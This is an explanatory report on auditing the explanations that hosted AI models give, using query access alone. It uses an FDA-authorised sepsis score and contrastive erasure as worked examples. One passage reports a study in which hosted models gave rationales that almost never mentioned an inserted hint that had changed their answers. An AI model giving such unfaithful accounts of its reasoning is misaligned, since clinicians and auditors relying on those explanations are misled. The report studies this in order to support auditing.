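# Auditing the explanations of hosted AI models through queries alone, with clinical AI as the test case

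## Hosted models, query access and faithful explanations

In query-only auditing, auditors send an AI model inputs they have chosen, change those inputs in controlled ways and compare the outputs. They use this method because many commercial models run on the vendor's own computers, where customers, regulators and researchers cannot see the program or the data behind it. The problem is familiar in medicine. Liu and Yang (2026) write in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* that a clinician or regulator who faces a prediction model wants to know what it computes, where it goes wrong and whether its surprising patterns are real, but often gets only predictions from a commercial model. Some vendors attach an explanation to each prediction. The explanation seems to show what the model computes, and an auditor can use queries to check whether it does.

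### A sepsis score and its contributing factors

Suppose a hospital requests a sepsis risk score for an emergency patient. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and early treatment improves the chance of survival. The hospital sends the patient's measurements to a vendor's server, which returns a score of 92 out of 100 and a list of contributing factors, including very fast breathing, low blood pressure and a high temperature. Did those factors affect the score?

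The details come from the Sepsis ImmunoScore, a real product made by Prenosis. In April 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it for patients in whom a doctor already suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture. *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction* (2024) describes it as the first AI software for identifying patients at risk of sepsis that the agency authorised. The medical-software consultancy Innolitics hosts a copy of the FDA's decision summary, which includes a sample result screen with the score of 92. The screen lists seven measurements as increasing the risk, including a respiratory rate of 63 breaths a minute, a systolic blood pressure of 77 and a temperature of 39.92 °C. It lists four as decreasing the risk: platelets, creatinine, the patient's age of 56 and a white cell count of 11.5. Albumin was unavailable.

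The two lists come from a method called SHAP. For each input, the software computes an attribution, a number for how much that input contributed to the patient's score. The attributions and a baseline, the average score in the training data, add up to the patient's score. The software estimates the attributions in a separate step, using 100 rounds of random sampling, so a mistake in them would not change the score of 92.

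Clinicians will probably read the list as a plain account of how the score was calculated. CLP Magazine's *Software for Rapid Sepsis Diagnosis Gets FDA De Novo Marketing Authorization* says the display reveals how each of the patient's parameters "was used to calculate their final sepsis score", a claim an auditor would want to test.

### What query access gives an auditor

A hosted model is one that its vendor runs and that everyone else uses by sending inputs and receiving outputs through an interface. *Development and validation of a machine learning model* describes a sepsis model that its developers placed on Nebula, the cloud service of the medical-records company Epic. Every hour, a batch job runs the model on data from the hospital's records and returns scores for use in alerts and a dashboard.

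Query access, or black-box access, means that the auditor chooses the inputs and observes the outputs without looking inside the model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defines it similarly. A hospital that orders scores for its own patients collects plenty of inputs and outputs, but its inputs are limited to the patients it has. To find out how the respiratory rate affected the sample patient's score, an auditor would resend the record with the rate changed from 63 to 16 and everything else the same. No real patient has that record, so the auditor needs an interface that accepts invented ones.

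For a product like the ImmunoScore, the division between what the auditor can and cannot see looks like this:

| Part of the system | Visible through queries? | In the sepsis case |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Yes, and the auditor chooses them | Up to 22 values, from age to lactate |
| Output | Yes | A score from 0 to 100 and one of four risk categories |
| Explanation | Yes | Factors that increase and decrease the risk |
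| Weights and code | No | A "forest" of 1,000 decision trees whose results the software averages |
| Training data | No | Records of 2,366 patients from three sites |
| Processing between record and model | No | Selection of measurements, estimates for missing values |

The bottom row is a bigger problem than it looks. A patient in an emergency department has many readings of the same quantity, and the vendor's software selects which ones the model receives. Ten of the 22 inputs are optional, and the software replaces any that are missing with estimates computed from the remaining inputs. If any of the other twelve is missing, it returns no score. So an auditor who deletes the lactate result to learn what it contributed still gets a score based on a lactate value, now estimated using the fast breathing and low blood pressure already in the record.

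An outsider knows about these steps only because FDA published them. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) use the term outside-the-box access for access to such material, which includes documentation, training data and deployment details. They also describe white-box access to the model's weights and internal activity, and grey-box access, which gives limited access to them. They point out that an auditor who can only query a system cannot study an input or output filter separately from the model it surrounds.

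It is not always clear whether query access includes a model's probabilities, and this affects the mathematics later. A risk model returns a number as its ordinary output, but a hosted language model may return only words. Both papers class the probabilities behind those words as grey-box information. If an interface withholds them, the auditor has to estimate them from repeated answers.

The two papers are fairly compatible, though their titles suggest a disagreement. Cen and Alur argue that query access is the least an auditor should have. With it, the auditor indisputably observes the system's own behaviour, the vendor keeps its trade secrets, and the same test still works after the vendor retrains the model. They concede that queries cannot show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Casper and colleagues reply, in effect, that this minimum is too little.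 There are so many possible inputs that auditors have to guess which ones matter, and a developer who knows the test cases can adjust the outputs on exactly those cases.

The first of these objections is weaker for the hospital's question than for audits in general, because the auditor has one patient, 22 values and a list of named factors, and so knows where to look. The objection is strong again once the vendor's claim covers all patients.

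### Four forms of vendor explanation

Explanations of clinical AI come in roughly four forms, and some are much easier to test than others. One form is a ranked list of factors, such as the ImmunoScore's. Each attribution in the list is a claim that one input raised or lowered a particular patient's score by a specific amount, which is about as definite as an explanation gets.

A heat map does the same job for an image, for example by colouring the regions of a chest X-ray according to how much they contributed to the finding. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat every heat map as a set of claims about which parts of the input mattered more than others, though their own examples colour the words of a text. An auditor can test those claims by covering the highlighted region and sending the image again. A clinician would also want to know why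 the region mattered, which the map doesn't show. If a chest drain lies across the highlighted region, the model may have responded to the drain or to the lung underneath.

A free-text rationale explains a model's answer in sentences. Bhowal and Mahanta (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, give a typical example, in which a model describes a dense, well-defined mass in the lower right lung, judges it a probable nodule and so answers yes. They studied openly released medical models, but patients are more likely to see this kind of explanation from a general-purpose chatbot. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, think that consulting such hosted systems informally is perhaps the most widespread use of language models in healthcare. Often the rationale is a chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a language model writes before its final answer. Those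 steps can influence the answer, but there is no guarantee that they did, or that they mention everything else that influenced it.

The fourth form is general documentation. Innolitics' copy of the summary shows that the ImmunoScore's result screen has a link labelled "How does it work and what does it mean?", which leads to pages on the algorithm's development, its clinical validation and how to read its output. FDA requires this sort of labelling for the whole class of device, including the make-up of the patient groups in the development data. The text is identical for every patient, so it cannot explain why a particular patient scored 92, but it can still commit the vendor to a testable claim. For instance, the 22 inputs include age but neither sex nor race, so if the list is complete, changing the recorded sex should not change the score.

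### Faithful, plausible, accurate

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reports what produced the model's output, and plausible if it convinces the people who read it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the two should be kept separate because an explanation can have either property without the other. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats plausibility as independent of both the explanation's faithfulness and the prediction's correctness.

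An explanation can also look wrong to a doctor but be faithful to the model, and the sepsis screen may be an example. It lists a white cell count of 11.5 among the factors that decrease the risk, although this is slightly above the usual upper limit and doctors learn to read a raised count as a sign of infection. SHAP measures each contribution against the training patients, all of whom had blood cultures because someone suspected infection, and among those patients a count of 11.5 may well be reassuring. FDA also cautions in its summary that clinically abnormal values sometimes contribute little. A doctor's surprise or approval is therefore only weak evidence about whether the list is faithful.

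Jacovi and Goldberg go further and rule out human judgement as a measure of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not have needed the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful. In their example, a system highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the explanations that highlight words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

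Much of what evaluators measure in clinical AI is whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reviewed the scoring schemes for medical language models and specified that they were looking at expressed reasoning, meaning the reasoning as written. They found only one clinical study that removed reasoning steps to test whether the stated reasoning had produced the answer, and it used multiple-choice questions. Theirs was a narrative review with one person screening the sources, so they may have missed some, but the imbalance is large.

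A third property, accuracy, measures the prediction rather than the explanation. In the ImmunoScore's validation study the area under the curve was 0.81, which means the score ranks a patient with sepsis above a patient without it about 81% of the time. That figure would be the same even if the screen ranked the contributing factors wrongly. Reproducibility doesn't show that an explanation is correct either. According to Innolitics' digest of the filing, the SHAP values of the ten leading features passed a reproducibility test with correlations above 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement, but an explanation that was wrong in the same way every time would also pass.

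A model can also give a right answer for the wrong reason. Afolabi and colleagues gave three hosted models from 2025 a set of medical exam questions, first without a hint and then with an added line stating the correct option. With the hint, the models correctly answered some questions they had previously got wrong, obviously because of the added line, so marking only the answers would have shown an improvement. The rationales should have disclosed this, but those from two of the three models almost never mentioned the hint.

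### What a behavioural test reaches

Queries provide behavioural evidence of whether a model's output depends on an input, and by how much, but they do not show which internal computation produces that dependence. For example, one sepsis model might apply a cut-off directly to the respiratory rate, while another might first combine respiratory rate and blood pressure into an intermediate measure of shock. If both models return the same score for every possible record, no query can distinguish them.

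Faithfulness is usually defined in terms of a model's inner process, which tests from outside cannot observe directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers therefore use proxies, and that because these rest on different assumptions, their verdicts can differ between tasks and models. One assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identified in the literature is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This is hard to believe of software in general, since one program can add two numbers while another looks up the sum in a table. Jacovi and Goldberg do not defend the assumption, and they expect that no explanation simple enough to be useful can be strictly faithful. They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is for a given task or region of inputs.

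How much the gap matters depends on what the vendor has claimed. It matters most for free-text rationales, because they describe reasoning steps. Bhowal and Mahanta tested whether a model's answer follows from its stated reasoning by changing one clinical detail in that reasoning, such as left to right, and checking whether the answer changed to match. They could give the edited text back to the model as outside evidence, which any interface allows, or insert it as if the model had just written it, which required open weights in their set-up. For one of their two models, 33.3% of answers matched the edit when it was given as outside evidence, compared with 73.5% when it was inserted as the model's own text. An auditor limited to the first method would have badly underestimated how much that model's answers depended on its reasoning.

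A list of contributing factors is easier to audit. "The respiratory rate raised this score" is a claim only about inputs and outputs, so the auditor can test it by lowering the rate and querying the model again. If the score drops, the list has some support. If it stays at 92, the list is in doubt but not yet refuted, since a systolic pressure of 77 might be enough to keep the score high on its own. When the model gives a diagnosis in words instead of a score, the auditor can use contrastive erasure, which removes a finding and measures how far the model shifts between two named diagnoses, such as sepsis and pulmonary embolism.

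## Contrastive erasure and how to estimate it from a hosted model's answers

Contrastive erasure extends a simpler measurement called plain erasure. In plain erasure, the auditor removes one feature from the input, queries the model again and records how much the output for one answer changes. Write x for the full input, x¬i for the same input without feature i, and q(t | x) for the model's output for a target answer t, such as the probability of sepsis. The plain erasure score of feature i is

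$$S(i) = q(t \mid x) - q(t \mid x_{\neg i})$$

A positive score means that the feature raised the output for the target. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, brought in a second answer, the foil f, and subtracted the same difference for it:

$$S^{*}(i) = \big[q(t \mid x) - q(t \mid x_{\neg i})\big] - \big[q(f \mid x) - q(f \mid x_{\neg i})\big]$$

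They did this because a language model picks each token (a word or part of a word) from tens of thousands, and a single score per input word mixes many reasons for the pick. Their example is the phrase "Can you stop the dog from", which the language model GPT-2 continues with "barking". Ordinary attribution methods usually give the most weight to the last word, "from", which explains why a verb ending in "-ing" follows but not why that verb is "barking". With "crying" as the foil, the important word is "dog", and with "walking" as the foil, it is "stop".

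The output q can be a probability or the logarithm of one. With logarithms, the four terms rearrange into

$$S^{*}(i) = \ln\frac{p(t \mid x)}{p(f \mid x)} - \ln\frac{p(t \mid x_{\neg i})}{p(f \mid x_{\neg i})}$$

Each fraction is the odds of the target against the foil, so the score is the change in log-odds when the feature is erased. The auditor needs only the probabilities of the target and the foil from each query.

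This form also lets an outside auditor recover some information about the model's internal values. A language model computes a raw value, called a logit, for every token, then exponentiates each logit and divides by the total of the results to get probabilities. That total is the same for target and foil, so it cancels in the log-odds, which equal the difference between the two logits. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who had their models' weights, set out to explain this difference in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*. An auditor can compute it from the two reported probabilities but cannot trace it through the model's layers.

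### Lactate and D-dimer

Suppose a hosted model takes an emergency note as input and returns a probability for each diagnosis. The note includes a raised lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen, and a raised D-dimer, a fragment that dissolving blood clots leave behind. The auditor sends the full note, then the note without the lactate result, then the note without the D-dimer result. The probabilities here are invented:

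| Version of the note | Sepsis | Pulmonary embolism | Everything else | Odds, sepsis to embolism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full note | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 2 to 1 |
| Without lactate | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2 to 1 |
| Without D-dimer | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 7 to 1 |

With sepsis as the target and embolism as the foil, the scores are:

| Fact removed | Plain erasure | Contrastive, in probability | Contrastive, in log-odds |
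|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| D-dimer | −0.10 | −0.30 | about −1.25 |

The plain score for lactate is 20 percentage points, the amount the result added to the probability of sepsis. It also added 10 points to embolism, so the gap between the two grew by 10 points, which is the contrastive score in probability. But sepsis was twice as likely as embolism both with and without the lactate result, so the log-odds of sepsis against embolism did not change. The result moved probability from the other diagnoses to these two in the proportion they already had. These numbers support a vendor's claim that lactate raised the risk of sepsis, but they count against a claim that it pointed to sepsis rather than embolism.

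The D-dimer result lowered the probability of sepsis by 10 points and raised that of embolism by 20, which gives the contrastive score of −0.30. Plain erasure counts only the 10-point drop, so it ranks D-dimer below lactate. The odds of sepsis over embolism are 7 to 1 without the D-dimer result and 2 to 1 with it. That is a reduction by a factor of 3.5, whose natural logarithm is about 1.25, so the log-odds score ranks D-dimer well above lactate.

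A weakness of log-odds is that the score can be large even when the model assigns both diagnoses very low probabilities. If removing a fact changes the probability of sepsis from 0.002 to 0.001 and that of embolism from 0.001 to 0.002, the score is about 1.39, which is larger than D-dimer's. An auditor should therefore publish the underlying probabilities next to the score.

Deleting the lactate line and replacing it with a normal result can produce different answers, so the estimate depends on which of these "without lactate" means. The method also removes one fact at a time, so two findings that can substitute for each other may both score close to zero.

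### Choosing the foil

A different foil can change the sign of a score. Suppose that "everything else" in the example is pneumonia. The odds of sepsis over pneumonia are 6 to 1 with the full note, 1 to 1 without lactate and 3.5 to 1 without D-dimer, which gives scores of about 1.79 for lactate and 0.54 for D-dimer. The same D-dimer result therefore counts against sepsis when the alternative is embolism but in favour of it when the alternative is pneumonia. Neither score is wrong, but saying that D-dimer "lowered the likelihood of sepsis" is incomplete without naming the alternative.

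Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) argue in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* that people usually explain an event by giving the reasons it happened instead of an alternative, leaving out whatever the two have in common. A reader who is told why a firm hired one candidate does not expect to hear that the person applied, since the other candidates did too. The reader can be misled by assuming a different foil, or alternative outcome, from the one the explanation uses.

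Jacovi and colleagues also measured how much the foil matters, using RoBERTa, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Models trained on this task tend to answer "follows" when the second sentence reuses words from the first. When they removed the information about shared words from the model's internal representation, its preference for "follows" over "neither" dropped by 0.433 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its preference for "follows" over "contradicts" dropped by only 0.006. An auditor who tried only "contradicts" as the foil would have concluded that shared words hardly mattered. Their removal method needed access to the model's internals, but the choice of foil matters just as much when an auditor can only send queries.

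Their scale is also useful to an outside auditor. It takes the target's share of the combined probability of target and foil, p(t) / (p(t) + p(f)), and subtracts the share after the removal from the share before it. In the sepsis example the share is 0.667 with the full note, 0.667 without lactate and 0.875 without D-dimer, so lactate scores 0 and D-dimer about −0.21. The share carries the same information as the log-odds but stays bounded when one of the probabilities is close to zero.

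The auditor can also use "anything else" as the foil. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this token by token in its main score, which compares each token's probability with the combined probability of all other tokens. Applied to the diagnoses in the example, the same comparison gives lactate about 0.81 and D-dimer about −0.44. This foil suits a claim about the risk of sepsis in general, but it is a poor test of a claim about sepsis versus embolism, where lactate had no effect.

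A vendor's explanation will rarely name the foil. The list on the ImmunoScore's screen, for example, names no other diagnosis. For a free-text rationale, the natural foils are the diagnoses a doctor would seriously consider for that patient. The auditor should choose them before running any queries, because an auditor who can try many foils can easily find one that makes a given fact look important.

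### Estimating the score from each kind of output

Contrastive erasure is easiest to estimate when the model returns a numeric risk. The auditor subtracts the risk for the altered record from the risk for the original, and one query per version is enough if the software always returns the same risk for the same record. But a model that returns only a risk of sepsis has one possible foil, the absence of sepsis, whose probability is one minus the risk. The contrastive score, measured in probability, is exactly twice the plain erasure score, so the foil adds no information. The auditor can test why the model rates sepsis as more likely than embolism only if the model also returns a risk of embolism.

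If the vendor states that the score is a probability, the auditor can convert it to log-odds, where the same change in percentage points is larger near the ends of the scale. A drop from 92% to 80% is about 1.06 in log-odds, while a drop from 52% to 40% is about 0.49. If the score is only an index from 0 to 100, the conversion is meaningless and the auditor should report points.

A hosted language model that reports log-probabilities, the logarithms of its token probabilities, needs slightly more preparation. Interfaces that offer them typically return only the most likely tokens at each position, often up to 20. The auditor asks a question with a one-token answer, such as A for sepsis and B for pulmonary embolism, and subtracts the log-probability of B from that of A. The auditor then repeats this without the lactate result, and the difference between the two values is the contrastive score.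 Letters are easier to use than full names, which may span several tokens or come after an opening such as "The most likely diagnosis is". The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, but Liao and colleagues point out that some closed interfaces give probabilities only for text the model generated, not for text the auditor supplies.

Sometimes the foil is missing from the list. The auditor then knows only that its probability is no higher than that of the last token listed. If A has a probability of 0.90 and the twentieth and last token has 0.001, the log-odds of A over an unlisted B are at least 6.8.

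When the interface returns only a label, the auditor has to ask the same question many times and count the answers. If 100 answers to the full note include 60 for sepsis and 30 for embolism, the estimated log-odds are ln(60/30), or 0.69. If the counts from 100 answers per version match the example's probabilities exactly, the 95% interval for D-dimer runs from about −2.05 to −0.46, which is enough to establish the direction of the effect but not much about its size. For lactate the interval runs from −0.69 to 0.69, so the auditor cannot conclude that lactate is irrelevant to the choice, because it could also halve or double the odds.

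Counting works only if the answers vary. Many interfaces have a temperature setting that controls how random the answers are, and for one-token answers a temperature of T divides the log-odds by T. At a temperature of zero the model always gives its most likely answer. In the example, the model gives sepsis a higher probability than embolism in all three versions of the note, so if the auditor offered only those two diagnoses, the model would answer "sepsis" every time and the auditor would see no effect from either removal.

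Offering only the target and the foil is called forced choice. It avoids wasting queries on answers that are neither, and the share of answers for the target estimates the share that Jacovi and colleagues use. But it also changes the question, because a model that would have answered "pneumonia" must now choose between two other diagnoses. To test how much the question's format matters, Liao and colleagues rescored 60 decisions in several formats on two open-weight models and compared the share of influence each format assigned to unauthorised evidence. The shares from a choice between two options correlated with those from direct scoring at 0.85 to 0.93, depending on the model and the order of the options. For yes/no questions, the correlations were 0.73 and 0.76. These correlations are high enough to rank effects but not to treat the formats as interchangeable, and an auditor should at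 least ask with the options in both orders.

### Which hosted models report log-probabilities

By late 2026, even the largest vendors offered only patchy access to log-probabilities. OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion* says that the supported settings differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models, which work through a problem in hidden text before they answer. Most of the detail comes from developers who posted their own tests on the vendors' forums. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, one developer writes that no OpenAI reasoning model had offered log-probabilities since o1-preview.

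Some later models do return log-probabilities if the developer switches reasoning off. OpenAI lists "none" among the levels of reasoning effort, and a developer in the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* obtained log-probabilities with that setting. But the same developer got an empty list when requiring answers in a fixed machine-readable format, which is otherwise a convenient way to get only a label. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer reports that a request for the top 20 log-probabilities worked on GPT-5.4 but had problems on the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. The older GPT-4.1 nano, which is not a reasoning model, accepts a request for 20, according to *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*.

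Google's models have been no more dependable in providing log-probabilities. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt got none from Gemini 3.1 Pro or Gemini 3.6 Flash, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reports that they worked with preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro until the API began rejecting the requests. Another contributor then found that they had stopped working on 2.5 too. A quota can also make the feature useless where it exists. *Get logprobs at output token level* describes a developer working with earlier Gemini models who hit a daily limit after three calls.

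These are individual reports, and vendors can change their interfaces. Before designing an audit around log-probabilities, the auditor should send a test query to the exact model with the exact settings, and should plan how to continue with labels alone if access to log-probabilities ends partway through. A clinical company that builds its product on one of these models may also pass on only the final text, even if the model's interface returns log-probabilities.

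### Hidden reasoning before the answer

Switching reasoning off to get log-probabilities means the auditor is testing a different configuration from the one the hospital uses. A fact may influence the model's answer more or less after several paragraphs of reasoning than it would if the model answered at once.

Leaving reasoning on would not give usable scores even if the interface reported the probability of the first visible token. The model has usually reached a conclusion by then, and the probability depends on the reasoning it wrote in that run. Suppose that 70% of the reasoning texts for a note end in favour of sepsis and 30% in favour of embolism, and that the model then gives the favoured answer a probability of 0.99. Over many runs, the model answers "sepsis" about 70% of the time, but a single query gives log-odds of either +4.6 or −4.6. Two identical queries can therefore differ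 by 9.2, which is over seven times the effect of D-dimer in the example.

The auditor has to average the probabilities over the runs and then convert the result to log-odds. Averaging the log-odds directly gives about 1.84 for these runs, whereas the overall probability of sepsis corresponds to log-odds of about 0.83. It is simpler to let the model reason as it normally would, record only the final label and repeat the query many times. This automatically includes the variation in reasoning.

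### Noise and the number of samples

An auditor who works from labels needs to know the baseline flip rate, which is how often the answer changes when the same input is sent again. If a model gives its usual answer 92% of the time and one other answer the remaining 8%, two identical queries disagree 2 × 0.92 × 0.08, or about 15%, of the time. The figures in this subsection are calculated, not measured on a real model.

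Suppose the auditor removes 20 facts from a note, one at a time, and sends each version once. Even if none of the facts has any effect, an average of about three of the 20 answers will differ from the answer to the original note. An auditor who took each change as evidence of reliance would mistake this noise for about three influential facts.

A real effect adds to the baseline. If removing a fact lowers the share of the usual answer from 92% to 77%, a query with the fact and a query without it disagree about 27% of the time, and 15 of those 27 percentage points would be there anyway. In log-odds this is a change of about 1.23, roughly the size of D-dimer's effect. To detect it with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of noticing the effect if it exists, and with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the auditor needs about

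$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.92 \times 0.08 + 0.77 \times 0.23)}{0.15^2} \approx 88$$

answers for each version of the note. A patient with 20 facts requires 21 versions, the full note and one for each removal, which comes to 1,848 queries, or some 1,850. If the interface reported exact probabilities, 21 queries would do.

The auditor can reduce the total slightly because every comparison uses the full note. Sending the full note 204 times and each of the other versions 71 times gives the same power with about 1,620 queries. With 20 tests at a 5% risk of a false alarm each, the auditor should expect about one false alarm per patient. Reducing the risk to 5% for all 20 tests together takes about 167 answers per version, or 3,500 queries. Smaller effects require far more answers, almost 590 per version for a fall from 92% to 87%.

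Log-probabilities are less noisy but not exact. Tan and colleagues note that running the same model at a different numerical precision can shift logits by up to about 0.5, so they studied only cases in which the target's logit exceeded the foil's by more than 1. A customer can't control the precision at which a vendor runs its model. The auditor should therefore send the full note several times, preferably on different days, and treat any score within the spread of those repeats as indistinguishable from zero.

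### Tests of contrastive attribution on language models

Most tests of contrastive attribution have used models whose weights the researchers had. Yin and Neubig used GPT-2 and the similar GPT-Neo, with sentences in which grammar determines the right word. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" rules out "herself". They checked how high each attribution method ranked the deciding word, and found that the contrastive versions generally did better than the plain ones. They erased a token by setting its internal representation to zero. No ordinary interface allows this, so an outside auditor has to edit the text instead.

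Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, ran similar tests with methods that split the logit difference into contributions from each input token. These methods, which also require the weights, agreed with the grammar more consistently than contrastive erasure did. This doesn't show that erasure is less faithful, because the model may not have used the word a grammarian would pick. Ferrando and colleagues left out two sets of sentences for this reason, as a model could have chosen the verb's form from "many" or "most" as well as from the noun. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, accordingly describe both studies as mainly about plausibility.

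Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had predicted. The students were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 63.1% with plain erasure and 64.6% with contrastive erasure. They rated contrastive erasure useful in 64.9% of cases and plain erasure useful in 46.5%. So adding the foil raised the explanations' perceived usefulness much more than it raised the students' accuracy.

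Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh designed a test of faithfulness that does not depend on human expectations. An attribution method picks the most important words in a text, and a second language model rewrites only those words to try to change the first model's answer. It starts with the top 10% of the words and stops at 50%. The more faithful the method, the fewer words should need rewriting. They tested two versions of Gemma-2b, a small open-weight model from Google, one trained for each task and one trained to follow general instructions. On film-review sentences, the second model rewrote 35.5% of the words for the task-trained version when contrastive erasure picked them, and 44.6% when they were picked at random. For the general version the figures were 40.8% and 44.8%, and on news articles no method consistently beat random choice.

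The general version is the better guide to a hosted chatbot, so the weaker results are the relevant ones. They come from a model that is tiny by current standards, and the scores again relied on zeroing internal representations. Even so, they are a reason not to treat an erasure score as the truth when judging a vendor's explanation.

In realistic tasks, it can also be hard to find a suitable foil. Tan and colleagues collected failures of small open-weight models on four standard benchmarks, covering instruction-following, long tasks with tools, mathematics and programming. For each failure, they looked for the first wrong token and an alternative that would have avoided the failure. They found a clean pair in 17% to 41% of failures, depending on the benchmark. For these pairs, attribution to the input words was usually enough to show what had gone wrong. For example, it showed that a model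 told to use no commas had given that instruction too little weight. In mathematics, many errors remained unexplained even after they traced the computation through the model's layers. They also checked their attributions by masking the highest-ranked words, and masking about two was enough on average to change the answer.

Choosing a target and foil is easier for an auditor of a diagnostic model than it was for Tan and colleagues, since sepsis and embolism are obvious candidates. But in a long rationale, the decisive mistake may be an early misreading of the note with no single alternative word, and the auditor would then face the same difficulty they did.

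Some methods need probabilities but not the rest of the model's internals. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) scores a prompt token by dividing the probability of the response given the full prompt by its probability when that token could have been anything, then taking the logarithm. This is plain erasure in log form, and subtracting the same score for a foil response would make it contrastive. The second probability is an average over every token in the vocabulary, weighted by how well each would fit the gap. The calculation therefore needs complete probability lists for text that the researcher supplies. Shilpika and colleagues obtained these by running eight small models themselves. A hosted interface that returns probabilities for only 20 tokens at a time is of little use for this calculation.

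Liao and colleagues came closest to contrastive erasure on hosted models. They studied whether evidence from unauthorised sources, such as an outdated address, affected an AI agent's choice of actions like sending an email. They mostly used open-weight models, but in a supplementary test they sent prompts to OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with and without the unauthorised evidence. They asked whether the context supported a given action and computed the log-odds of "yes" over "no" from the first token. They discarded a few results because "yes" or "no" was missing from the list of top tokens, and the other closed interfaces they tried gave them no usable log-probabilities.

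The 120 decisions in this test came from the open-weight audit, where unauthorised evidence had a strong influence on half of them and a weak influence on the other half. On GPT-4o mini, removing the evidence shifted the log-odds by 3.69 on average in the strong group and 2.98 in the weak group. On GPT-4o the shifts were 1.41 and 1.45, so the two groups looked the same. The measured effects were sizeable on both models, as even a shift of 1.4 changes the odds by a factor of about four. It is unclear why the groups differed only on GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o may respond to different evidence than the open-weight models do, or the yes/no question may be too crude a substitute for scoring the action itself.

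## What it means to remove a clinical fact

An erasure score depends on how the auditor produces the record "without" a fact, and there are several ways to do it. If the fact is a raised lactate, the auditor can delete it, black it out, enter a normal value, try values seen in similar patients or have a language model rewrite the note as though nobody had measured lactate. The scores then mean different things:

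| What the auditor does | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| Deletes the line or leaves the field blank | The effect of this result compared with no mention of the test |
| Marks the result as redacted | The effect of the result when the record still shows that someone ordered the test |
| Enters a normal value | The effect of a high result compared with a normal one |
| Averages over values from similar patients | The effect of this result compared with what the rest of the record would suggest |
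| Has a language model rewrite the note | The effect of the result, plus anything else the rewriting changed |

A hypothetical model returns a sepsis risk of 0.60 for a patient with a high lactate. If a normal value replaces the high one, the model returns 0.20, so the effect of the high result is 0.40. If the field is left blank, the model returns 0.12 because it treats a blank as "not ordered", so the effect is 0.48.

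Whether an auditor deletes a fact or replaces it can change what they find, not just the size of the effect they measure. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked three hosted models which of two bake-sale volunteers was incompetent, a rich man double-checking the oven or a low-income man asking for help with the measurements. All three almost always answered that nobody could tell. When the question no longer mentioned wealth, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o often picked the man who asked for help, so the mention of wealth had apparently made them cautious. When the two men's wealth was swapped instead, GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely to pick the man asking for help, who was now rich. An auditor who tried only the swap would have found this bias but not that mentioning wealth at all made the models more cautious.

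### Averaging over likely values

A normal lactate is a natural replacement for a high one, but many facts have no obvious normal value. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, proposed averaging the model's output over all the values that could plausibly stand in the gap. If v is a possible replacement for feature i, the output without the feature is

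$$p(y \mid x_{\neg i}) = \sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{\neg i})\; p(y \mid x_{\neg i}, v)$$

The first factor is the probability of the replacement given the rest of the input, and the second is the model's output with that replacement. Suppose 70% of patients with otherwise similar records have a normal lactate and 30% have a high one. The average risk is 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.32, so the effect of the high result is 0.60 − 0.32 = 0.28. To score the effect in log-odds, the auditor averages the risks first and then converts to log-odds, which gives an effect of about 1.16.

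Kim and colleagues removed words and took the probabilities of the replacements from BERT, a language model trained to fill gaps in text. For a laboratory value, the auditor could take the probabilities from the hospital's records. Each replacement value takes at least one query, but a few values are usually enough. Kim and colleagues ignored words with a probability below one in 100,000, and *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) reached the same conclusions with only the ten most likely words.

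Sending the model the average lactate value is not a valid shortcut. If a normal lactate is 1 and a high one is 5, the average for these patients is 2.2. A model with a cut-off at 2 would treat this as high and return 0.60, so lactate would seem to have no effect.

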